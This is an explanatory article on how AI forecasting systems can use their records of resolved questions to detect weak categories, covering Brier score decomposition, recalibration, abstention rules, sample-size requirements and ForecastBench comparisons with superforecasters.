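# Can AI forecasters learn from their own record which questions they cannot predict?

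## What it means for a forecaster to know its limits

An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with a search engine and other tools, that assigns probabilities to future events, such as an election result, a central bank's next decision or a rise in protests in a country. On some live tests, these systems now do about as well as skilled human forecasters, though their accuracy varies with the subject, the format of the question and how far ahead the event is. Anyone who kept the forecasts can score them once the outcomes are known. A system that has run for some months therefore has a record of its past forecasts and the outcomes of the questions that have resolved.

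A forecaster's record may show that its probabilities are too high on some kind of question and should be lowered. Or it may show that the probabilities on some kind of question carry no information about the outcome, in which case no adjustment can add any. A forecaster that knows its limits has to tell these cases apart on questions it has not yet seen.

### From question to outcome

A forecasting question comes with rules for settling it. *AlphaBet* (2026) is a paper on training forecasting agents, which are language models that choose their own next action, such as a search, before they answer. Its prompt gives the agent the event, the exact criteria and source of measurement, the resolution date, and a forecast date to treat as today. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the forecast as an estimate of P(Z = 1 | Iₜ), where Z is 1 if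 the event happens and 0 if it does not, and Iₜ is the information available before the forecast time t. The forecast time must come before the resolution. If the model gets information about the outcome from its training data or from a search result dated after t, the score no longer measures forecasting, a problem called leakage.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that works in up to ten steps. At each step, the model writes down its current probability, a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. It then searches the web, opens a page, fetches a data series, or submits its forecast. Filters are meant to remove anything published after the forecast date.

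One of Murphy's examples is the question of whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. The agent started at 50% and fell to 5% after a search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 65% after it found President Trump's executive order and the change on Google Maps. Several more searches did not change its estimate. At the last step it submitted 28%, because it reasoned that the site used static map images, which take years to update. The name did not appear in time. Four other runs missed the point about static maps, and the average forecast of all five runs was 57%.

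### The Brier score and its parts

The usual measure of such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference (p − o)² between the stated probability p and the outcome o, averaged over questions. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and a forecaster that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The run that ended on 28% scored 0.08, while the five-run average of 57% would have scored 0.32. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the measure for weather forecasts and added up the errors on "rain" and "no rain", so its scale ran from 0 to 2. Current work on yes-or-no questions generally uses half that figure.

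Squaring has a useful consequence. Suppose a forecaster gives the same probability p to a group of questions and a fraction q of them come true. The average score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) rearranges into

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The score is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging raises it. The second part, q(1 − q), remains even when the forecast probability is exactly right.

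That remainder makes raw Brier scores hard to compare. If only 5% of the questions in a set come true, a forecaster that knows only this can answer 5% every time and score below 0.05. The Brier skill score corrects for this by measuring improvement over a reference forecast. It equals 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference score), so zero means no better than the reference and a negative value means worse. The most common reference is a constant forecast of the base rate, the share of questions in the set that come true. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, made this comparison on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, giving each model only the question text. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 on, the base rate scored 0.216. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183, a skill of about 15%, and the small model Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.234, a skill of about −8%. Qwen did better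 than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, but worse than a constant forecast of the base rate.

A forecaster can lose points through poor calibration or poor discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 80% of the events given an 80% probability should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Sanders (1963), who studied weather forecasts by instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described forecasting as two tasks. The forecaster first sorts occasions into classes from less to more likely, which requires discrimination, and then assigns a probability to each class, which requires calibration.

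A forecaster can rank events well by how likely they are and still give them the wrong probabilities. Brier published a check of 85 rain forecasts in which rain became steadily more frequent as the stated probability rose, from 7% of cases in the lowest probability class to 50% in the highest, where the forecasters had said 80% or more. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

Arithmetic separates the two abilities exactly when a forecaster uses a limited set of probabilities. Group the questions by stated probability, and compare the share that came true in each group with the stated figure and with the overall base rate. Then

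Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its true share. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's true share and the base rate. Both averages weight groups by their size. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by its complement, and the forecaster has no influence on it. (Meteorologists call the first two terms reliability and resolution.)

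Everything so far applies to any set of questions, but the interesting sets are categories, which are groups that someone defines by subject, format or horizon before scoring. The horizon is the time between a forecast and the event that settles it. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ask for eight forecasts on each question drawn from a dataset, differing only in horizon, from seven days to ten years.

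### Two bad records

A forecaster might answer 100 questions in each of two categories, with 60 in each resolving yes. In category A it answers 80% every time. In category B it answers 90% on 50 questions, of which 40 resolve yes, and 60% on the other 50, of which 20 resolve yes. It is overconfident in both categories.

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability (came true) | 80% (60 of 100) | 90% (40 of 50); 60% (20 of 50) |
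| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.225 |
| Score of the 60% base rate | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.04 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Brier skill score, before and after | −17%, 0% | 6%, 17% |

Recalibration means adjusting stated probabilities by a rule learned from resolved questions. The simplest rule replaces each stated probability with the share of questions that came true when the forecaster stated it. In B, 90% becomes 80% and 60% becomes 40%, and the score improves to 0.20, well ahead of the base rate. In A, 80% becomes 60%, which is the base rate, and the score improves only to 0.24. Recalibration corrects probabilities that were too high in both cases, but it cannot lift A above the base rate because the forecaster never separated the questions that would come true from those that would not. The meteorologists Zhu and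 Ebert write that, for weather forecasts, statistical methods can always correct reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution by fitting the forecasts to what was later observed.

A can easily miss its own failure if it only counts how often it beats the market. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives the example of an agent that forecasts 80% on a question the market prices at 60%. If the event happens, the agent scores 0.04 and the market 0.16, where lower is better. If it does not, the agent scores 0.64 and the market 0.36. If the true probability is 60%, the agent beats the market on six out of ten such questions but scores 0.04 worse on average, because its losses are more than twice as large as its wins.

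The verdict on A depends on how the category is defined. A might mix two subjects of 50 questions each, with 40 coming true in one and 20 in the other. A rule that corrects each subject separately would then answer 80% and 40%, and score the same 0.20 as in B. The discrimination would come from the record and the subject labels, not from the model's reading of the individual question. This is one reason to keep records by category, but it also creates a temptation to keep subdividing the questions until some division looks good.

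Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that replacing each probability with its observed frequency can never worsen the score on the questions that supplied the frequencies. If a forecaster never states the same probability twice, every group holds one question, each "frequency" is 0 or 1, and the recalibrated record has a perfect score but no predictive value. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) makes grouping less arbitrary with a method that finds the groups from the data while keeping the forecaster's ordering. But no grouping method can show whether the pattern will last. If only 40 of the next 100 questions in A come true, the corrected answer of 60% scores 0.28, as bad as the original.

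### Three responses

Faced with a bad record in some category, a forecaster can recalibrate, fall back on a reference forecast, or decline.

Recalibrating changes the forecaster's numbers but keeps its judgement. This works well for B. It does no harm to A, but the resulting 60% looks like an opinion about the particular question when it only reflects the category.

Falling back openly replaces the forecaster's judgement with a base rate or, where people are betting on the question, a market price. In B this would lose real discrimination and raise the recalibrated score from 0.20 to 0.24. In A it would not worsen the score. The quality of the fallback matters a great deal, and Siegert recommends using something better than a long-run average where possible. His example scores forecasts of European summer temperatures with a relative of the Brier score for continuous quantities. Using the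 previous year's temperature as the reference cut the forecasts' measured resolution from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees. Murphy compared four language-model agents with a reference that used no language model, only market prices where they existed and base rates elsewhere. Only his own agent beat it overall by a statistically significant margin.

A base rate is an estimate, though. Brier pointed out that a forecaster does not know in advance how often it will rain and has to rely on past frequencies. A new kind of question may have no past frequencies to rely on.

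Declining, or abstaining, means giving no forecast on a question or category. It is measured by coverage, the share of questions the forecaster answers, and selective risk, the average error on those answers. Over A and B together, the uncorrected forecaster scores 0.2525, a little worse than always forecasting 50%. If it declines A, coverage falls to half and selective risk is 0.225. If it instead recalibrates both categories, it answers every question with an average error of 0.22. Declining A removes the worthless forecasts but doesn't correct B's overconfidence. A forecaster that declined A and recalibrated B would reach 0.20 on half the questions. Whether that is better than 0.22 on all of them depends on whether the user is better off with no answer or an uninformative one.

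Some tests don't distinguish between a model that declines to forecast and one that falls back on a default forecast. In ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues replace a missing forecast with the crowd's forecast on market questions and with 50% on dataset questions. They treat a missing forecast as a model error, and they acknowledge that using the crowd's forecast may seem overly generous. A model that gave no forecast on any market question would score exactly as well as the crowd on those questions.

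### A weak category and an uncertain question

Under the Brier score, a forecaster has no reason to decline a question just because it is unsure of the answer, since its probability already expresses that doubt. The right forecast for a fair coin is 50%, which scores 0.25, and even a forecaster that understands coins perfectly can't improve on it. In category A, the forecaster was fairly sure every time but knew nothing about the individual questions. So how high or low a forecaster's probabilities are is a poor guide to which categories it is weak in.

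Psychologists make a similar distinction in people. *The future of metacognition research* separates "local" confidence in one decision from "global" beliefs about one's performance over longer periods, and suggests that each may shape the other. For example, a student's confidence in one answer may affect her estimate of how she did on the whole exam, which may in turn affect her view of her academic ability. In the three experiments of *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, people did short blocks of a visual task and formed global estimates of their performance quite efficiently, sometimes without feedback. But local and global confidence can differ. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed a theory of people's confidence in their general knowledge. They used it to predict a systematic difference between people's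 confidence in single answers and their estimates of how many answers they got right in the long run, and confirmed the prediction in two experiments.

For language models there is more direct evidence that confidence in single answers is a poor substitute for a record. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve particular problems in factual recall, law, mathematics and scientific coding. When one model was confident and another was not, the confident model was hardly more likely to do better, after adjusting for differences in overall ability. The models had some shared sense of which problems are hard for language models, but almost no sense of their own particular strengths. These were not forecasting questions, and the models could answer only yes or no, so the result applies to forecasters by analogy. The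 analogy seems fair, because a forecaster has even less to judge itself by, with no answer it could check at the time.

A model also cannot safely rely on another model's record. In the Polymarket study by Li and colleagues, geopolitics was the best category for Claude Opus 4.1, with a Brier score of 0.102, and the worst for Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.229. Each score covers only 34 questions, so the difference may be partly luck, but it is large for two versions of the same product. Even when a model uses its own record, a resolved outcome does not directly reveal which predictive factors it missed or misused, as Chang, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *ForecastCompass*. Recalibrating, falling back and declining don't require that information, only enough resolved questions to show how the forecasts in a category compare with what happened.

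## When declining pays, and how much record it takes to know

The formula for the Brier score of a group of questions also gives the expected score on a single question. If an event has probability q given the forecaster's information, and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Recalibration can remove the first term if the forecaster makes the same mistake on many questions. Only better information can reduce the second term, by moving q towards 0 or 1.

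Whether to answer at all depends on how this expected score compares with the cost of saying nothing.

### The price of silence

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule in general form. Each refusal carries a fixed penalty c, and the system should decline whenever the expected loss of its best answer exceeds c.

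Under the Brier score, a calibrated forecaster who states a probability p has an expected loss of p(1 − p). The forecaster should decline when this is greater than c, the loss assigned for declining. If c is 0.21, that means declining between 30% and 70%. The forecaster would answer at 20%, where the expected loss is 0.16, but decline at 40%, where it is 0.24. If c is 0.25 or more, a calibrated forecaster never does better by declining, because p(1 − p) is never above 0.25.

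The rule fails if an overconfident forecaster applies it to its own stated probabilities. Suppose declining a question scores 0.21. In category A of the earlier example, the forecaster said 80% every time and 60% of the events happened. Its stated probabilities imply an expected score of 0.16, so it would answer, but its actual average was 0.28. The forecaster therefore has to recalibrate before deciding which questions to decline. Once corrected to 60%, the forecasts in A have an expected score of 0.24, and the forecaster should decline them all. In category B, the forecasts of 90% become 80% and are worth giving, while the forecasts of 60% become 40% and are not. This policy averages about 0.198 per question over both categories, compared with 0.22 for answering everything after recalibration and 0.21 for never answering.

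Most research on declining uses factual questions, where the answer is right or wrong and carries no probability. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) score a correct answer 1 − τ, a mistake −τ and an abstention 0, where τ is a threshold the user picks. Answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds τ. At τ = 0.85, one mistake cancels more than five correct answers. A model that must name a country's capital can express doubt only by abstaining, whereas a forecaster can also express it by giving a probability of 50%.

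Users often can't say how large the penalty for declining a question should be. Franc and colleagues consider two alternatives, in which the user either limits selective risk and maximizes coverage, or sets a minimum coverage and minimizes selective risk. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, which is to answer questions whose expected loss is below a threshold, decline those above it, and, if necessary, decide at random whether to answer those exactly on it.

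### The risk-coverage curve

Moving the threshold changes both how many questions the forecaster answers and how well it scores on them. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called this the risk-coverage trade-off, and the curve that plots it is now the standard way to show the performance of a system that may decline to answer.

Suppose the chances in a large set of questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and a forecaster knows every one of them. If it answers every question, its average score is 0.167. If it declines questions with chances between 30% and 70%, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 0.12. If it answers only below 10% and above 90%, its coverage is 20% and its selective risk is 0.047. When each declined question is given a score of 0.21, the best of these policies is to decline between 30% and 70%, which gives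 an average score of 0.156 across all questions. This is only about 0.01 lower than answering everything, because the declined questions would have scored 0.237 on average, not much worse than the 0.21 given for declining.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a simpler problem than forecasting, in which some unknown rule always gives the correct label. Their curve runs from a classifier that answers everything with the lowest error it can achieve to one that never errs and answers as much as that allows. The best strategy for never erring is to answer only when all the candidate rules that fit the past examples agree. With finitely many candidate rules, this strategy declines a smaller share of inputs as examples accumulate, but with infinitely many, it has to decline everything in some cases. A forecaster is worse off still, because even one that knows the true chances can expect a perfect score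 only on questions whose outcome is already certain.

The curve also shows why two systems that decline at different rates are hard to compare. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models. One attempts 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other attempts 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. The paper therefore compares error rates at equal coverage. It also notes that withholding answers at random reduces the number of wrong answers without improving any decision.

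A model that declines the right number of questions can still decline the wrong ones. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose whether to attempt a mathematics problem or pass it on. It chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%, but 21% of its choices were wrong.

In forecasting, selective risk can fall as coverage falls even when the forecaster can't identify its weak spots. The forecaster in the example above has no weak spots, but its selective risk still falls because questions with chances near 50% give every forecaster bad scores. A forecaster can get this result just by declining close calls. It shows that it can identify its weak spots only if, as it declines more questions, its score on the rest improves relative to a reference forecast on the same questions.

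### Is an honest base rate always better than silence?

Chow's fixed price suits a user for whom silence has the same consequence every time, such as postponing a decision at a known cost. More often, the user of a silent forecaster falls back on another probability r, such as a base rate or a market price. Let q now be the chance given all the information behind both p and r. Silence then costs the user (r − q)² + q(1 − q). An answer costs (p − q)² + q(1 − q), plus whatever it costs to produce, which we can call k and express in the same units. The uncertainty q(1 − q) cancels, and declining pays when

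(p − q)² + k > (r − q)².

Under this rule, the forecaster should answer only if its estimate is closer to the true chance than the fallback's, by enough to cover the forecaster's cost. The event's uncertainty no longer affects the decision.

The two rules can give very different results for rare events. If a forecaster says 15% for events that happen 5% of the time, its average score is 0.0575. With c at 0.21, it would answer all of them under Chow's rule, although anyone who knew the base rate would score 0.0475. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how far this distorts averages, using a hypothetical test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster that is perfect on the rare events but no better than chance on the coin tosses averages about 0.125. One that is no better than the base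 rate on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses averages about 0.1 and looks better.

A serious objection to declining is that a forecaster with no information beyond the base rate can state the base rate instead. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. If it knows only the base rate b, it can state b and expect a score of b(1 − b), which is never worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

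A test by Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, makes the objection concrete. They replayed the news from January to March 2026 to AI agents, day by day, and asked 330 open-ended questions on which the agents had to name possible outcomes and give each a probability. Their skill score is 1 for a fully confident correct answer, 0 for no prediction and −1 for putting all the probability on wrong answers. If an agent names one outcome with probability p and its true chance is q, the definition implies an expected score of

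q² − (p − q)².

If an agent states a probability p equal to the true chance q, its expected score is q², which is never below the zero it would get for staying silent. An agent does worse on average than staying silent only if p is more than twice q. For an outcome with a true chance of 20%, the average score is 0.04 for stating 20%, zero for stating 40% and −0.12 for stating 60%.

Several agents scored below zero when run in their standard software, so they would have scored higher by saying nothing. Correcting their probabilities might have helped more. By the formula, an agent that states 60% for outcomes with a 20% chance would do better to divide its probabilities by three than to decline. Open-weight models' scores also rose above zero when Goel and colleagues added forecasting guidelines and better tools for memory and feedback.

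The objection is right that a proper scoring rule alone never gives an honest, well-informed forecaster a reason to decline a question, but the objection leaves out three things.

One reason to decline a question is to save computation. In a single run, GPT 5.5 used 12.4 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on the 330 questions, or about 38,000 per question. That research is wasted if the resulting forecast is no better than a base rate that anyone can look up. A forecaster that declines a whole category can do so before it searches for anything. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, deciding whether to attempt a problem took about 151 tokens.

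Another is misplaced trust. Users can mistake a bare base rate for the product of research into the particular question. They may then stop looking for better information or give the forecast too much weight when combining it with others. If users read it, a label such as "base rate only" would address this without requiring the forecaster to decline.

The third is that the forecaster has to estimate the base rate. If it uses the share of n past questions that came true, its expected score on the next question is b(1 − b)(1 + 1/n). With ten past questions and a true base rate b of 50%, that is 0.275, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Using information from other categories reduces the problem, but in a new category with only a handful of resolved questions, a base-rate forecast can still score worse than always saying 50%.

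### Three causes of a bad category

A category can go badly because it is hard for everyone, because this forecaster lacks information, or because it misreads the information it has. To separate these in a score, take all the questions on which the forecaster gives the same probability p, and let q be each question's chance given everything that anyone could know at the time. The average score is then

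(p − average q)² + variance of q + average of q(1 − q).

The variance is the part of the score that comes from giving the same probability to questions with different chances. If category A mixes two subjects with true chances of 80% and 40%, its score of 0.28 consists of 0.04 for the average gap, 0.04 for failing to tell the subjects apart, and 0.20 that no forecaster could avoid. Recalibrating the category as a whole removes only the average gap.

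On some questions, almost all of the forecasting error is unavoidable. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) gives two examples of questions that fail to distinguish better forecasters from worse ones: the roll of a fair die, and whether Apple's share price will be above a given figure on a given date. More research doesn't consistently improve forecasts on either.

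In the real world nobody observes q, since each event happens or doesn't happen only once. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) estimated q in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using simulated worlds. They paused a simulation, gave 24 language models a written report on its state, and asked about its future. Then they ran the simulation forward 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of runs in which an event occurred closely estimates q, so they could score a forecast f by (f − q)², which leaves out the unavoidable error.

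One of their simulations was FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete. On 750 questions with true chances between 5% and 95%, no model beat the base rate, which came from matching questions in other games. The best model had an excess score of 0.103, against 0.074 for the base rate. The game was still partly predictable from other games, since the base rates had a correlation of 0.47 with the true chances, while no model's forecasts got above 0.27. The failure of all 24 models was therefore not evidence enough that the game was unpredictable. Lee and colleagues similarly note that most of the quantities they ask about in the game grow strongly after the moment of the report, and that other games show this growth more directly than the report does.

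That looks like missing information, but models can also forecast poorly when they have the information they need. For a simulated epidemic, Lee and colleagues computed a forecast from the standard equations for how an infection spreads, using only figures from the report the models were given. Without vaccination, only 7 of the 24 models beat that forecast.

In a further FreeCiv experiment, Lee and colleagues asked the models for a forecast, revealed one true fact about the later course of the game, and asked the same question again. When the fact changed the chances, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, and the new fact did not improve average accuracy across all the questions.

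Comparing a forecaster's scores with those of others on the same questions helps to tell the causes apart. If no one beats the base rate, including people and systems with different sources and methods, the category is probably hard for everyone, and stating the base rate is the best available answer. If others beat the base rate using sources that this forecaster lacks, it may need those sources, which can be tested by supplying them and seeing whether its forecasts improve. If others beat the base rate with the same material, this forecaster is misreading what it has. The FreeCiv result is a warning against relying on a panel of similar models for this comparison, because they may all lack the same information.

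Misreading is a good candidate for recalibration when it is consistent, but not when it is erratic, because then there is no single direction in which to correct it. The error was consistent in Lee and colleagues' simulated city, where every model overestimated the chance of rare events. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30% on events with an average chance of 1.5%. Some overestimation was to be expected from any imperfect forecaster, because Lee and colleagues chose these questions for their low chances.

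*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) divides the difference in Brier score between trained versions of a model and the original into bias, information and noise, where noise is variation in the forecasts unrelated to the outcome. Two of the trained versions improved on bias and information but lost some of the gain to added noise. These figures are estimates because the division depends on a statistical model of how forecasts arise. A simpler check for one kind of noise is to run the forecaster several times on the same question and see how much its answers vary.

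### How many questions it takes

All of this assumes that a category's scores reflect more than luck. The measure for a category is the forecaster's score minus the reference forecast's score, averaged over its questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends such paired comparisons because the same questions tend to be hard for both systems, and subtracting removes much of that shared variation. The standard error of the average, which measures how far it typically differs from the true value by chance, is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions.

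Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 0.25. A gap of 0.03 then equals two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a result seriously, when n is (2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.03)², or about 280 questions. With that many questions, a forecaster whose true gap is 0.03 has only about a 50% chance of crossing the threshold, because luck makes the measured gap smaller than the true one about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 560 questions.

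| Gap in Brier score | Questions for the gap to equal two standard errors | Questions for an 80% chance of detecting it | Questions for the gap to reach a threshold corrected for twenty categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25 | 50 | 57 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 200 | 230 |
| 0.03 | 280 | 560 | 630 |
| 0.02 | 625 | 1,260 | 1,430 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 5,040 | 5,700 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. A record of a few hundred forecasts can therefore reveal a category where the forecaster does very badly, but not one where it is only slightly weak.

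σ depends mostly on how far the forecasts are from the reference. If the forecast is always p, the reference is always r, and a share q of the events happen, σ is 2|p − r|√(q(1 − q)). In category A, with forecasts of 80% against a base rate of 60%, σ is about 0.20, so the standard error over 100 questions is 0.02. The gap of 0.04 in A just reaches two standard errors, which is barely enough to show that the forecaster does worse than the reference there. In category B, the forecaster's advantage before recalibration is 0.015, which is less than one standard error, so 100 questions aren't enough to show that it does better.

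Published figures for σ fall on both sides of 0.2. *Foresight Arena* calculates that it takes about 350 resolved predictions for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02 over market prices, and about four times as many for an advantage of 0.01. This implies a σ of around 0.13 to 0.15, which is plausible for agents whose forecasts stay fairly close to the market's.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) measured how deliberation among language models changed their scores on 202 questions. It used log loss, a different scale that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. When different models shared the same information, deliberation improved the score by 0.020, with a standard deviation of 0.117. When each model had different information, the improvement was 0.022, but the standard deviation was 0.237. Only the 0.020 improvement was statistically significant. With the larger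 standard deviation, 202 questions are enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.047 or more, over twice the observed improvement.

Few categories have enough questions to meet these requirements. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown by subject of 6,402 ForecastBench questions. Environment and energy has 98, arts and recreation 117, and science and technology 259, all below 280. The largest subject, security and defense, has 3,353, of which 3,220 come from a single database of armed conflicts.

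### Looking at twenty categories at once

The more categories a forecaster checks for weakness, the more likely it is that one will look weak by chance. Suppose it is as good as the reference in each of twenty categories. In any one category, the chance that it appears worse by at least two standard errors is about 2.3%. If the categories are independent, the chance that it appears that much worse in at least one is 37%.

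The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. Terven and colleagues used it for five comparisons chosen before the test, replacing 95% confidence intervals with 99% intervals. For twenty categories, the threshold rises from two standard errors to about three. With σ at 0.25, a gap of 0.03 then needs about 630 questions per category to reach the threshold, or more than 12,000 in total. Narrower categories raise the threshold further by adding comparisons, and they also leave fewer questions in each category.

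The correction reduces false alarms, but it doesn't measure how bad the forecaster's worst category is. Suppose the forecaster has 2,000 resolved questions in twenty categories of 100, again with σ at 0.25 and no real differences from the reference. The standard error in each category is 0.025, and the worst of the twenty will on average look 0.047 worse than the reference. On the next 100 questions in that category, the expected gap is zero, so the category will on average appear to improve even though the forecaster hasn't changed.

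This is regression to the mean, and it also happens when the categories really differ. Suppose the true gaps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the worst-looking category will then appear about 0.06 worse than the reference, but its true gap will be only about 0.023, so more than half of the apparent weakness is luck. The real fraction depends on how much the categories truly differ compared with the standard error, so it grows as the record gets longer.

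This makes almost any remedy look effective. If the forecaster writes itself a warning about its worst category, or someone changes its instructions for those questions, its next scores there will probably be better whether or not the change helped. Declining the category also hides the problem, because there are no new scores to show that the forecaster would have done fine. Paleka and colleagues describe the same effect at the top of a ranking. The best of many forecasters has usually been lucky as well as good, so its score overstates its ability.

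### Questions that share an event

The calculations so far treat every question as a separate piece of evidence, but forecasting questions are often related. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that in September 2024 forecasts American politics and economics for 2025. Many of the outcomes depend on who wins the presidential election. A system that assumes one winner and answers everything accordingly is about equally likely to look brilliant or terrible. Even if its record contains a hundred questions, they mostly measure that one guess.

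Miller allows for this by computing clustered standard errors, which account for correlations among questions in the same group. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times as large as the ordinary one. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the test gave about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. On two other tests the ratio was 1.9 and 1.1, so the size of the correction has to be estimated from the data.

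If each event produces m questions, and the score differences on questions about the same event have a correlation of ρ, then n questions give about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten questions per event and a correlation of 0.3, the 280 questions needed to detect a gap of 0.03 are equivalent to only 76 independent ones, so the forecaster would need about 1,040. Such correlation is likely among ForecastBench's eight forecasts at different horizons on the same dataset question, and among questions about conflict in neighboring countries during the same war.

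Large events can also affect many categories at once. Paleka and colleagues mention that the COVID-19 pandemic affected almost every kind of question. A forecaster that misjudged it could have forecast badly in health, economics, travel and sport during the same months, and its record would show four weak categories because of one mistake.

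## Where AI forecasters do well and badly, by format and subject

Two live tournaments, ForecastBench and FutureEval, compare AI systems with skilled people on questions about real events. In 2026 the best systems roughly caught up with the people in both. The results by format and subject are less settled. Some weaknesses recur across studies, some disappeared within a year, and some may reflect how hard the questions were.

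### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Each round of ForecastBench, the benchmark by Karger and colleagues, has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions from platforms such as Polymarket and Manifold, where people bet on events or post probabilities for them. The human comparison group consists of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, who answered one set of questions in July 2024.

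In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and a system from Cassi AI had since become the first named entry to rank above them on market questions. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent material, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like judgment, because dataset questions reward looking up figures and working out base rates.

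The one-sided p-value for the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was 0.41, and the values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show that accuracy is equal. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

It also reported 17 submissions ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and ranks a system after about ten days. These early rankings can change quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved.

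Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, it objects that the institute is comparing steadily improving machines with human forecasts from 2024. Those forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment also doubts that market questions are a separate kind of question. Two of the institute's own examples are whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and both can be answered from sports databases or climate records.

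The complaint about the old baseline has some merit. Because the human and AI forecasters answered different questions, ForecastBench has to adjust their scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score on the same questions. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 market questions from their round that have resolved, and the market scored 0.100. Their 0.017 margin over the 2024 markets is comparable to the same margin in 2026 only if markets are as hard to beat now as they were then. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but appears not to have published any results by early December.

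### What a market-question score measures

Every market question in ForecastBench comes with a market price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system can score well by repeating that price. According to the benchmark's managers, quoted by Good Judgment, GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices.

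*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved market forecasts, examined how many forecasters added information beyond the market price. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results to 5%.

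Dominus describes the 442 as having lost to the price they were shown, but ForecastBench scored them against a newer price that is slightly harder to beat. It uses the market price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the one in the prompt. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer one scored 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. A forecaster that copied the price in its prompt would trail the newer price by about 0.008, and some of the 442 may have done no worse than that. On the public leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries scored no better than the older price. The other 69 scored better, though that count does not account for luck.

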